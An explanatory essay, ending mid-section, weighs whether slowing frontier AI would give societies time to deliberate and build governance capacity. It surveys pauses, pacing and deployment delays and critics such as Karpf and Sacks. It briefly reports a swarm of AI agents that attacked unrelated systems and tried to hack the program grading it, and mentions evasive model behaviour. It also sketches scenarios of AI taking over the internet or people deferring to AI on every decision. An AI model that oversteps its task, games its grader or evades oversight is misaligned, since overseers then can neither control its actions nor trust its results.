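# Whether extra time produces democratic deliberation and governance capacity for advanced AI

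## What it means to gain time for society to decide on AI

Since 2023 researchers, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have called for slower development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Most give safety as their main reason, saying that engineers do not yet know how to keep very capable systems under control and need time to learn. Many also argue that decisions about such a consequential technology belong to the public and its representatives, who take much longer to decide than a company takes to build its next model. They say slower development would give society time to make those decisions.

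In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking his own industry to slow the rate at which AI improves. His main concern is technical safety, but in passing he plainly states a political reason for gaining time. He writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that more time for public deliberation "is surely a good thing".

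Before extra time can lead to a binding decision on AI, people have to take up the question, hear evidence and argue about it. Legislators have to write a law, and an agency has to hire staff who understand the models. Whether extra time brings these things about is a question of fact, and a person can answer it either way and still want AI to slow down for safety's sake.

### Pause, pacing and deployment delay

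The proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at any given time and the companies that build them, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. There are three ways to gain time on these models. Under a pause, companies stop development for a fixed period or until someone allows them to resume. Under pacing, they continue development but only at a limited rate. Under a deployment delay, they develop a model at full speed but cannot release it until someone has inspected it, and they can start on the next model in the meantime.

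A pause is a halt, for a set or open-ended period, to the development of more capable models. The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter whose signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium, a general term for an agreed or legally required suspension of an activity.

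A pause of fixed length may gain society little or no time to decide on AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's account of a 2023 debate among people who feared AI, records that the organisers could not find one participant willing to defend a plain six-month pause. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for training their next big model, so the pause might not have delayed them at all. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, and companies could catch up in one jump afterwards. Some participants preferred a "regulatory pause", which would last until a working regulator existed, whereas a fixed pause would end on schedule even if no regulator had been built.

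Pacing means slowing the rate at which frontier AI improves. Amodei writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposes a legal waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its future models. AI now does much of the work of building AI, so keeping the newest model out of that work slows the development of later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed one large training run by six weeks.

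Such measures can gain less or more time than their length suggests. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that itself wants a full pause. A 60-to-90-day waiting period, applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Delaying a single training run by six weeks would push back dangerous capabilities by two or three days. The waiting period gains more because it applies to each new model, while a company that delays one run continues the rest of its research. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions, but they suggest that the pacing measures now proposed would likely gain days to months.

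A deployment delay holds back the release of a finished model while development may continue. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it postponed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Earlier that summer, US officials made OpenAI hold back the full release of GPT-5.6 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A delay like this gives society time before people use a model. However, the model already exists, its maker can learn from it, and voters have to form a view of something that few of them can try.

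### What the time is supposed to produce

Deliberation means people forming a judgement after hearing evidence and one another's reasons, as a jury does. If the same twelve people were asked before the trial whether the defendant was guilty, they would give only a first opinion. The difference matters for AI because campaigners often cite public support without distinguishing first opinions from deliberated judgements.

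Governance capacity means the laws, powers, staff, money, knowledge and access that let public bodies make decisions about AI and enforce them. To keep restaurant kitchens clean, for example, a town needs a hygiene law, paid inspectors who understand the danger of a broken fridge, the right to enter unannounced, and the power to close a restaurant. If any one of these is missing, the others lose most of their value. A handful of firms control the development of frontier AI, and few people outside them know how it works.

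A country can have democratic deliberation without governance capacity, or the reverse. Its citizens may reach a careful judgement that no office can carry out, or a capable agency may act without consulting them. The signatories of the 2023 letter mostly wanted capacity: new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing, and liability for harm. They said little about deliberation beyond insisting that unelected technology leaders must not make society's decisions about AI.

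A trigger is the event that gets an institution to start acting, such as a customer's food poisoning that prompts an inspection. Process time is how long the institution then takes to get from starting on a matter to having rules that apply in practice. Some process time will not shrink however capable the technology becomes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) points out that more intelligence cannot make an election happen sooner than a constitution allows.

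A slowdown can help by delaying a capability until rules are in force. Suppose a legislature takes up a matter at date *s* and needs *p* months to put rules into force, while the capability that worries it arrives at date *c*. The rules come in time if *s* + *p* ≤ *c*. A slowdown of *d* months delays the capability to *c* + *d*. If the legislature starts today and needs 24 months, and the capability is 20 months off, a six-month slowdown lets the rules take effect two months before the capability arrives.

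That result depends on the legislature starting today. If it acts only once a striking new model appears, and that model is ten months away, the rules arrive in month 34, fourteen months late. A six-month slowdown moves the striking model to month 16, the rules to month 40 and the dangerous capability to month 26. The rules are still fourteen months late because the slowdown delays the trigger as much as the danger, so *d* cancels out. Real institutions fall somewhere in between, since an accident with a model already in use can prompt them to act however fast development is. Still, much of the dispute depends on whether legislatures start early or wait for an alarming event.

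### Necessary, helpful or enough

"Society needs more time" can carry three claims of very different strength, and people slide from one to another without noticing.

One claim is that extra time is necessary because, at the present speed of AI development, publics and governments cannot decide before AI settles matters for them. Cases in which a government built a competent body, or a public reached an informed judgement, without a slowdown are evidence against this claim.

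A much bolder claim is that time is enough by itself, so that a society with an extra year will use it for debate and lawmaking. Hardly anyone would endorse this, but a proposal that specifies only the length of a pause relies on it, which is why Astral Codex Ten remarked that social and political preparation "depends on some kind of plan".

A middle position is that time helps if other conditions hold. Amodei belongs here when one reads past the single sentence, since he also tells his readers to use whatever time they gain wisely. This claim is nearly impossible to refute until someone lists the conditions. They might include a plan, the authority to make companies comply, and public information. On the last of these, Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee whom thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, says that democratic decisions are impossible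 while the public and policymakers lack the facts about what companies are training. If these conditions turn out to matter much more than time, the claim is still true but becomes a poor argument for a slowdown.

### The pacing problem

The worry that law lags behind technology long predates the current debate over AI. Legal scholars call this lag the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) as a fast-developing technology affecting society "too quickly for governments to protect people through laws and regulations". Either old rules stay in force after the thing they were meant for has changed, or no rules cover a new problem. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei illustrates the lag with Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*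 who needs a whole day to say hello.

The pacing problem is the gap between the speed of technology and the speed of rulemaking. Despite the shared word, pacing is only one way to close it. Marchant proposed the opposite, making rules faster. He favoured "soft law": guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that no court enforces directly but that companies may still have reason to follow, for instance because journals or insurers insist on them. His own evidence for it was mixed. He and a colleague collected 634 such programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring they delivered what they promised.

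Marchant also offers a little evidence on whether time is enough. Around 2006 he took part in discussions where some people insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Fifteen years later the United States still had no law specific to it. This is one case, and lawmakers may have thought the existing rules were adequate. It counts against the idea that time alone produces laws, but leaves open whether time helps a government that is already trying to regulate.

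### Who has asked for time

The calls themselves have changed in character over less than four years.

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its pause letter, which had drawn more than 30,000 signatures when Aguirre (2024) looked back on it in *The Pause Letter*.
- October 2025: the same institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories want a ban on developing AI that far surpasses people until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and "strong public buy-in", as the institute announced in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.
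- June 2026: in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that "societal structures" and safety research can keep up.
- July 2026: more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help develop the means of a slowdown without asking for the slowdown itself.
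- September 2026: Amodei, in his first essay, called on companies to begin slowing and counted public deliberation among the benefits.
- November 2026: in his second essay he proposed principles for legislation, speed limits included, and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

In 2023 the petitioners mostly asked the companies to stop, and they wanted the institutions built during the halt. By the summer of 2026 the companies' own staff were asking for the institutions so that a slowdown would be possible later. The superintelligence statement differs from both by making public buy-in a condition for lifting the ban. Its signatories did not specify whether a favourable poll would be enough or whether people would first have to deliberate.

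Favaro and Clark acknowledged that a single company could stop tomorrow, but that this would mainly change who is in the lead and would not create "the wider deliberative process that is currently missing". Part of their reason is that rivals would carry on, so the world as a whole would gain little time. But their remedy is to organise conversations among policymakers, researchers, civil society and other companies, which can begin before anyone slows down.

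These arguments lead to three positions. Some hold that people and governments are capable of deciding about AI, but that companies are moving too fast for them to do so. Others answer that time alone would achieve little without a reason to act or the power to make companies obey. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, comes close to this when he replies to Amodei that outside monitoring of AI companies will not work without the force of government behind it, whatever the companies promise about their speed. A third group wants to build the institutions first, whatever the pace of development. Thezvi, who endorsed the employees' letter, argues that if a slowdown ever becomes urgent, it will be too late to start building the means to carry it out.

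## The case that societies need more time

People who want AI slowed for democracy's sake rarely set out their reasoning in steps. Assembled from their essays, letters and campaign posts, it goes like this:

1. Frontier AI improves in months.
2. Legislatures, agencies and voters need years to settle a matter.
3. So at the present speed, companies and their customers settle many questions about AI before anyone else has taken them up.
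4. It is hard to reopen a question that practice has already settled.
5. If AI improved more slowly, publics and governments could decide more of these questions on purpose.

A reader can accept the first four statements and still doubt the conclusion, because it also requires that people spend the extra months deciding. Most people who make the argument assume they will.

### Months against years

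In their June 2026 piece for Anthropic, Favaro and Clark measure the speed of AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can reliably finish alone, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks of about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of twelve hours. Task length used to double every seven months but has recently doubled about every four.

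If a legislature spends two years on a bill and this trend holds, models will go from doing twelve-hour tasks to doing tasks 64 times as long, which is more than four months of full-time work. At the older rate of doubling, they would reach tasks of about three weeks. The technology would still have changed by the time the legislators finished, but it would be much closer to what their witnesses had described.

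The calculation extrapolates a trend, and that trend matters more for some laws than for others. A rule that makes companies liable for harm applies however capable the model is, but a rule that lists the dangerous things a model must not be able to do may be out of date when it takes effect.

Those who argue for more time treat the slowness of government as obvious. Favaro and Clark write that AI able to build its own successor could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for", and Amodei makes the same point by comparing politics to Treebeard. *We're not ready* (2023), an early version of the argument, was concerned more with slow engineering and research than with slow lawmaking. Its writer put the risk of transformative AI arriving within a few years above 10%, and thought the world would ideally pause at once because better information security and advances in the science of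 controlling AI would take years or even decades.

If government is as slow as this argument assumes, it may also be too slow to impose a slowdown. On the AI Futures Project's blog, a reader disputed the claim that the US government could order companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, replying that no law lets anyone do this and that the legislative process is too slow for the timelines under discussion. Unless companies slow down voluntarily or an existing statute already gives an agency the power to make them, the state would have to decide on and enforce a slowdown through the same slow process that the slowdown is meant to give more time.

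Favaro and Clark expect major changes even if AI models never improved again. Their company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in its first weeks of use on important software, and the difficulty now is patching them fast enough. Of the futures they describe, the one in which progress stalls would give governments and societies the most time to adapt, but they think it is unlikely. A pause would give legislatures time to prepare for what the next model could do, but less time to deal with effects on jobs, since employers would keep putting existing models to use.

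### Questions settled by default

Societies can often regulate a technology late, after living with it for a while. The case for giving them more time is strongest when late regulation isn't an option.

Elmore and De Simone, the executive director and organising director of the campaign group PauseAI US, give the fullest account of this danger in *Pausing AI is Progress*. They imagine that engineers succeed in building a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people, and that it serves human interests. Because it judges better than people do, people defer to it when they write laws and plan for the future. They come to depend on it until, without any vote, it makes all the large decisions and humans live on as "a domesticated species", perhaps happily. Elmore and De Simone say it hardly matters whether a reader finds this story plausible, because there are many like it. They object to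 building such a system before anyone has thought the possibilities through, and so accepting whatever happens "by default".

They would therefore continue a pause after the technical problem was solved. Before development resumed, they would want national and global guardrails that people have good reason to trust, plans for mass job losses, and safeguards against control by a few very rich companies or a single country. They would also want broad consent, and suggest a global referendum to get it. Finally, they would want a cultural shift in which people think more deeply about the future and count later generations among those who matter. These conditions draw on the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of the "Long Reflection", which holds that once humanity is safe from catastrophe, it should take time to work out what it ultimately values.

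Outsiders could check some of these conditions, such as whether a government has a plan for job losses. But nobody could say when a cultural shift was complete, and no existing body could hold a global referendum. A pause with all these conditions attached might last for generations, which Elmore and De Simone might accept, since they count an indefinite pause among the options to weigh. Their argument is weaker on what would happen during the pause. They say it would be "filled with research, learning, social reflection and innovation", but give no example of a technology whose halt had this effect.

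The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026) makes a more everyday case. The writer fears that a lot of technological change in a very short time will strain a social infrastructure that is "already quite fragile". In the writer's view, competition and debt will keep the leading companies from slowing down on their own, and a slower pace would give people a chance to adapt. However, workers can retrain and schools can change their exams without any vote on whether the technology should exist, so a slowdown might give people plenty of time to adapt and still leave every important decision with the companies.

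Some decisions companies make are harder to reverse than others. A parliament can change the rules on using AI to screen job applicants in any session. But once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and thousands of people have copied them, nobody can recall the model. For superintelligence, the claim that decisions could not be reversed rests on reasoning alone, and by the time anyone could observe whether it was true, it would be too late to act on the answer. That is a fair reason for caution, but it also means that the strongest part of the argument for more time has the least evidence behind it.

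Some supporters argue from fairness instead. *The perpetual technological cage*, by one of the signers, backs a ban because, without a global consensus, "the risks will be shared by all, but the upside won't". This argument would hold even if every decision were reversible, because people who bear a risk have a claim to be asked first.

### A ban that lasts until the public agrees

That signer was supporting the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, complaining that companies were pursuing dangerous technology without "broad public consent". The signatories want a ban that would end only when there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in.

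The ban has no end date, so it stays in place if the public never considers the question. Inaction would then favour caution, whereas it now favours whoever builds fastest. Lifting the ban would require both scientific and public agreement, so the public could refuse even if the scientists were satisfied.

This is the most direct proposal anyone has made for preventing settlement by default, but it is weaker as a way of producing deliberation. People can withhold their agreement without having thought about the matter, and a ban that stays in place because of their indifference is also a kind of default. The signatories also had a more modest aim, which was to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose a rush, according to the accompanying text reproduced in TheZvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The organisers added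 polling in their favour, but a poll of this sort records first opinions.

### What the companies want time for

The call for more time that drew the most attention in 2026 came from inside the industry, in a September essay by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei. The essay is 3,800 words long, according to a *New York Times* count cited in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), and one sentence of it is about the benefit to public deliberation.

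Amodei thinks slowing AI "made little sense" when people first proposed it in 2023. His question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Trying to solve the alignment problem (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) on them felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, however, give researchers an almost endless supply of real faults to examine.

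Two developments persuaded Amodei that the time had come. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has improved drastically faster, mainly because AI now does more of the work of building the next generation. In an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents also attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program that was grading it. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the internet.

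So he asks for "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He believes that if researchers used the time to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. His plan starts with outside evaluators who have the same access as employees, then moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then to coordination with authoritarian governments. In the middle stage, which he calls "Democratic Coordination", companies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support. "Democratic" therefore refers to where the companies are based.

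*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) argues that little of what a company learns with more time reaches the public. Amodei expects the time to help with running operations well, alignment, interpretability (the science of what happens inside a model) and testing. Ball argues that the knowledge from all four stays inside the company, and that none of it gives an ordinary person anything to read before deciding whether to trust a model's answer. She calls this "pacing without publishing". That charge is too broad, because her main example comes from research that Anthropic had published two weeks earlier, and she reports that its outside evaluators may publish their findings without the company's editorial control. She has a stronger case when she reports that Anthropic's guide for users of its coding tool did not mention the evasive behaviour its researchers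 had described. If citizens are to deliberate, somebody has to put what the company learns into a form they can use, and an extra year of laboratory work will not do that by itself.

Amodei asks what you would do with the extra time, and in 2023 the answer for democratic institutions was different from the answer for safety research. Safety researchers may have needed better models to make progress, but a legislature could have hired technical staff, set up a reporting duty or decided who pays when software causes harm without waiting for an AI capable of deceiving people. However, most voters in 2023 had seen little of AI beyond chatbots, and people find it hard to debate a danger they cannot picture. Amodei chose his timing to suit research, and the best time for public decisions may be years earlier or later.

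Others think he asks for far too little. Lifland writes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is nowhere near that long, he thinks the two countries would probably have to agree on it. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate. His reasons are also technical, but many years would include several elections and enough time to see a major law through from start to finish, while one or two years might include neither. The democratic case therefore depends on how hard alignment is, which engineers dispute.

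The essay's reception raised the question of who would control the extra time. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya answered that Amodei was making a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. A self-interested person can still make a good argument, so the accusation does not show that deliberation would fail to benefit from more time. It does point to a real gap, because the public would have no say in the slowdown if the companies chose how long it lasted and what to do meanwhile.

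### An option to slow down

In June Favaro and Clark had asked only for the option of a slowdown. According to To Vima, they thought slowing AI to gain time would "likely be a good thing" and proposed a global agreement. The "societal structures" they wanted to see keep up could be courts, schools or trade unions. They treated society's readiness, like the technical work, as something that can fall behind, which is more than most company statements do, but the phrase leaves open what "keeping up" would look like.

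In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" write that industry, government and society at large "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. Oversight is part of governance capacity, but their list does not include public debate.

Both appeals depend on rivals joining in. Favaro and Clark say a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, calls this an extremely complex process of AI arms control. Gaining time for governments to build institutions would thus itself require difficult international institution-building.

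In its *Statement* (2026) on Anthropic's warning, the Future of Life Institute recalled that nobody had heeded its call for a pause three years earlier. Those three years are a rough test of the claim that societies cannot act without a slowdown, because whatever legislatures, agencies and publics achieved between 2023 and 2026, they achieved while development continued at full speed.

### A first pause as practice for later ones

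People who favour a pause at some point disagree about when it should happen. Some think it should come as late as is safe, because more capable AI will give safety researchers more help. They also suspect that the public and governments will tolerate only a limited amount of pausing, and that an early pause without visible danger would turn people against a later one.

The case for pausing AI development as soon as possible, which became prominent in 2026, starts from the fact that an industry cannot stop on the day someone decides it must. Development continues during the time it takes to build support, write the rules and negotiate with other countries. Nobody can tell precisely how dangerous a new model is, so waiting for certainty means starting late. A halt would also cost more money the closer AI comes to human ability.

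The most original part of the argument concerns how a pause changes the government and public that carry it out. A government that has paused AI once has the legal orders, monitoring methods and experience to do it again. A public that believes technological progress is unstoppable would see its institutions stop something, and might then demand more of them. These benefits come from the act of pausing, however people use the extra time. Even a short pause could produce them, so the argument holds even if a few months are too few for a law or a public debate.

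The Covid pandemic is an awkward precedent. Before 2020 most people would probably have agreed that a dangerous epidemic could justify drastic measures. Governments then imposed lockdowns, which grew unpopular after the first. Opponents organised, and many people seem to judge the restrictions more harshly now than they did then. States now know far more about running a lockdown but may find it harder to get consent for another. This suggests that practice makes governments better at carrying out such measures but does not necessarily make societies more willing to use them. That willingness depends on whether people afterwards think the measures worked and were fair.

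Defenders of an early pause can reasonably reply that lockdowns closed schools and kept families apart, while a halt to training new models would leave most people's lives unchanged because their chatbots would still work. But a pause that few people notice would hardly be a vivid demonstration of public power. To teach the public that its institutions can steer technology, a pause would have to be visible and popular, and produce a result that people could recognise as a success.

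Another objection is that without stated conditions for extending or lifting a pause, many people who might support one will not, because they cannot tell what they are agreeing to. Critics point to nuclear power, where they say a regulator whose whole purpose is to prevent accidents gets no credit for the electricity a new plant would produce, and so has every reason to keep refusing. Others answer that legislators never get the amount of regulation exactly right, and that too little is also dangerous. The Statement on Superintelligence and the list by Elmore and De Simone are both attempts to specify when a ban should end, but neither names anyone to decide whether the conditions have been met.

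A pause may also require less preparation than this argument assumes. The US government got OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 without years of preparation, and a sufficiently frightened government could probably tell its few leading companies to stop training and work out the details later. On this view, political will is slow to develop, so the advance work should go into building public support. An agreement with China would still take long negotiations, since each side would have to trust the other's monitoring. The GPT-5.6 episode is also only partial evidence that a state can improvise a pause, because holding back a release is easier than stopping development.

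### Which steps evidence can test

Researchers measure the speed of AI progress, though task length is only one way to do so. They can also measure the speed of government by counting the time from a bill's introduction until its rules become binding, as long as they separate the time the process takes from the time spent waiting for a triggering event.

The conclusion depends on whether people use the time they gain, which is also a factual question. Researchers can test it by checking whether anyone debated, legislated or hired during past scientific moratoria and the 2026 delays to AI models. If such work happened just as often without a delay, lack of time was not the obstacle. Testing the claim that one pause makes the next easier would require cases in which a government suspended the same activity twice, with some record of public support before and after.

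The claim that defaults are hard to undo can be tested only partly. Historians can look at how often societies reversed the course of earlier technologies, but anyone who thinks superintelligence is unlike those technologies will not accept the comparison. The preference for deciding on purpose is a value, so someone who trusts markets more than parliaments to find good uses for a technology could accept every factual claim above and still see no reason to slow down.

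## The case that time alone builds little

The case for more time depends on people using the time they gain, and critics doubt they would. A few think nobody could do anything useful with extra time, at least at a given moment. Amodei thought this about a pause in 2023. Most think extra time may help, but only if people know enough about the technology, or can make the companies comply, or have institutions able to change. Several of these critics themselves want AI development to slow down. Others expect a slowdown to build a great deal and fear the results.

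### Deciding before anyone can see the effects

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily but doesn't know what to change, because nobody knows what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is plain, jobs, factories and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. A British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from unsurfaced roads, because that was the harm it could see. When the larger effects became obvious, people had already arranged their lives around driving.

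If the commissioners had won a five-year halt in the improvement of cars, they would probably have spent it discussing dust. A pause in AI development has the same problem, because nobody can find out what a model does without building it. A parliament debating superintelligence during a pause would have only forecasts to discuss, and citizens who distrust forecasts would have little reason to change their minds.

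How much this matters depends on the kind of slowdown. During a pause, people keep using the models already on the market, so an education ministry could use the time to study how chatbots have affected homework, though it would learn little about later models. During a deployment delay, the public learns nothing about the new model. Pacing gives people more time with each generation of models before the next arrives, so by Collingridge's reasoning it is the most useful of the three for public judgement.

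However, people also come to depend on the models they are learning about. A pause does not slow this, so AI already in use becomes harder to change as the public learns more about it. A pause helps with the next generation of models, because the public would have learned from the present ones before coming to depend on the next. Those lessons are useful only if the next models do similar things on a larger scale.

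Early effects of AI will sometimes be small versions of later ones, and this is the best reply to the argument. The AI agents that attacked unrelated computer systems in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident did little damage, but a legislator can use the case to ask who should pay for the damage from such an attack and how quickly a company should have to report it. A swarm of agents that breaks into a few systems is a small version of one that breaks into many, whereas dust was not a small version of the suburb. The reply fails for effects that have no small version. For example, no pilot study can show how a country would change if its government deferred to AI on every large decision.

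Collingridge thought that forecasting a technology's social effects was mostly hopeless. He advised governments to keep their decisions easy to correct, by favouring reversible options and looking for errors early, rather than wait until they knew more. For AI, that might mean a legal power to withdraw a model from sale, or a rule that hospitals keep a way of working without AI. Legislators can write such rules without a pause in AI development and without knowing which harm is coming, so his dilemma is a better argument for starting early than for slowing down.

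### The other side uses the months too

A slowdown gives supporters and opponents of AI regulation the same amount of time, and opponents can move quickly. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that President Trump responded two days after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, and called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force. Two days later, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reported a split within the industry as well.

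Sceptics of pausing conclude from cases like this that having more time does not guarantee using it well, so anyone who asks for time has to explain why the people who would use it badly will not win. Some made-up numbers show how far the point goes. Suppose that in any month a legislature has a 2% chance of passing a strong AI law and a 4% chance of passing a law that blocks regulation, for instance by forbidding its states to regulate AI, and that whichever passes first settles the matter.

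| | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Strong law | 17% | 26% |
| Blocking law | 35% | 52% |
| Neither | 48% | 23% |

The odds between the two laws are one to two after both one year and two years, but the extra year makes both laws more likely by reducing the chance that nothing passes and the companies decide. Whether people who want regulation should welcome the extra year therefore depends on how much worse a blocking law would be than no law. If a blocking law would only leave the companies deciding, as they would with no law, the extra year is a clear gain of nine percentage points. If it would also restrict what later governments could do, the extra year could easily be a loss.

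The best reply is that a bill's supporters need extra time more than its opponents do. Opponents only have to block the bill until the technology has made it irrelevant. If AI improves more slowly, they have to block it for longer, and some of them will lose a vote or an election in the meantime. The bill's chances may also change as voters learn more, or as the money behind each side changes.

Events during the slowdown would also matter. An accident would help the people who want rules, since alarming events tend to lead to legislation, while quiet months would help their opponents. The Internet Governance Project (IGP, 2026), a digital policy research group, begins its criticism of Anthropic's June proposal by noting that three years after the 2023 pause letter, AI has spread, humans have survived, and unemployment is 4.3%. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, thinks fears about AI are overblown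 and told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

Advocates of a long pause face an awkward problem, because if the pause works, nothing terrible happens and the pause then looks unnecessary. Vaccination campaigns have the same problem once a disease becomes rare, but health authorities can at least point to old records of the disease. A government that had paused AI would have only forecasts and a few small incidents to point to.

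### Who decides how long it lasts

Karpf, who writes about the politics and history of the internet, wants AI to slow down, but he objects to Amodei's version because the companies would control it. He thinks Amodei is probably sincere but puts commercial ambition first. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and Karpf remarks that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

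Karpf's main example is Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, the same access as employees. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have an effect because the government requires them and can impose enormous fines, while Anthropic's evaluators would be there by invitation. He also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and its rivals offer top engineers eight or nine figures. Evaluators earning a fifth as much as the employees around them would eventually apply for jobs like theirs, and evaluators on equal pay would have to get it from the people who fund Anthropic. Karpf thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001, more than it would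 resemble banking supervision.

A legislature cannot plan around a voluntary slowdown. A parliamentary inquiry that needs two years must be able to count on having them. If a company can end its waiting period whenever a rival catches up, the subject of the inquiry may change halfway through.

Karpf's remedy is government force. In his newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he argues that AI companies would slow down to avoid ruinous fines if the law made them pay when their products hack websites and officials enforced it strictly. He also agrees with Lina Khan, former head of the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection and competition agency), that the commission could already be much more aggressive. On this view, governance capacity would produce the slowdown, so calls to gain time first and build capacity later have the order backwards.

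Sacks, who was the White House's chief adviser on AI until March 2026 and now chairs the president's council of science advisers, reaches part of the same conclusion from the other side of politics. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he told the two companies they are the frontier and can simply agree not to build superintelligence. He also told them to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors, "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for a system of official approval that would replace product liability, the rule that a maker pays for harm its product causes. Like Karpf, he doubts that METR is independent.

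Sacks's position is appealing because anyone who thinks the work too dangerous can stop doing it. But a company that stops alone mostly gives a rival the lead, and antitrust law may forbid rivals from agreeing to stop together. Amodei says only that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", so the companies may be freer to act together than their appeals suggest. Sacks would also let the companies alone decide how long the slowdown lasts and what it is for, which Karpf objects to.

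The two critics agree about liability, and Europe will soon provide a test of it. Constantin writes that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a victim need not prove that the maker was careless. Courts in liability cases hear evidence from both sides, which is more deliberation than most AI policy gets. But they usually act after the harm is done. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to deter the very large disasters that worry Amodei most.

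Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies to this line of argument by rejecting the theory that companies talk of danger to get rules that shut out their competitors. He points to a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. He adds that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence against a plot, but Karpf's argument does not depend on one. Karpf says that a sincere person in Amodei's position still has conflicting interests, which a survey of academics cannot disprove.

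A better reply is that Amodei has since asked for legislation. He had already called on governments to make other companies accept embedded evaluators. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the principles for legislation in his November essay, which include compulsory risk assessment, testing and auditing, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. These proposals make the comparison with Enron much weaker, because no outside authority closely watched Enron's auditors. They don't settle Karpf's other complaint, that Anthropic favours rules that burden its rivals more than itself. Whether that complaint applies to the November proposals depends on details, above all the size of the penalties and whether an official or a company decides that a waiting period is over.

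### Controls that outlast their purpose

Some critics accept that extra time would be useful but fear what a government would have to build to get it. They predict that a temporary halt would become permanent, and that a long halt would require the state to monitor a great deal of ordinary computing.

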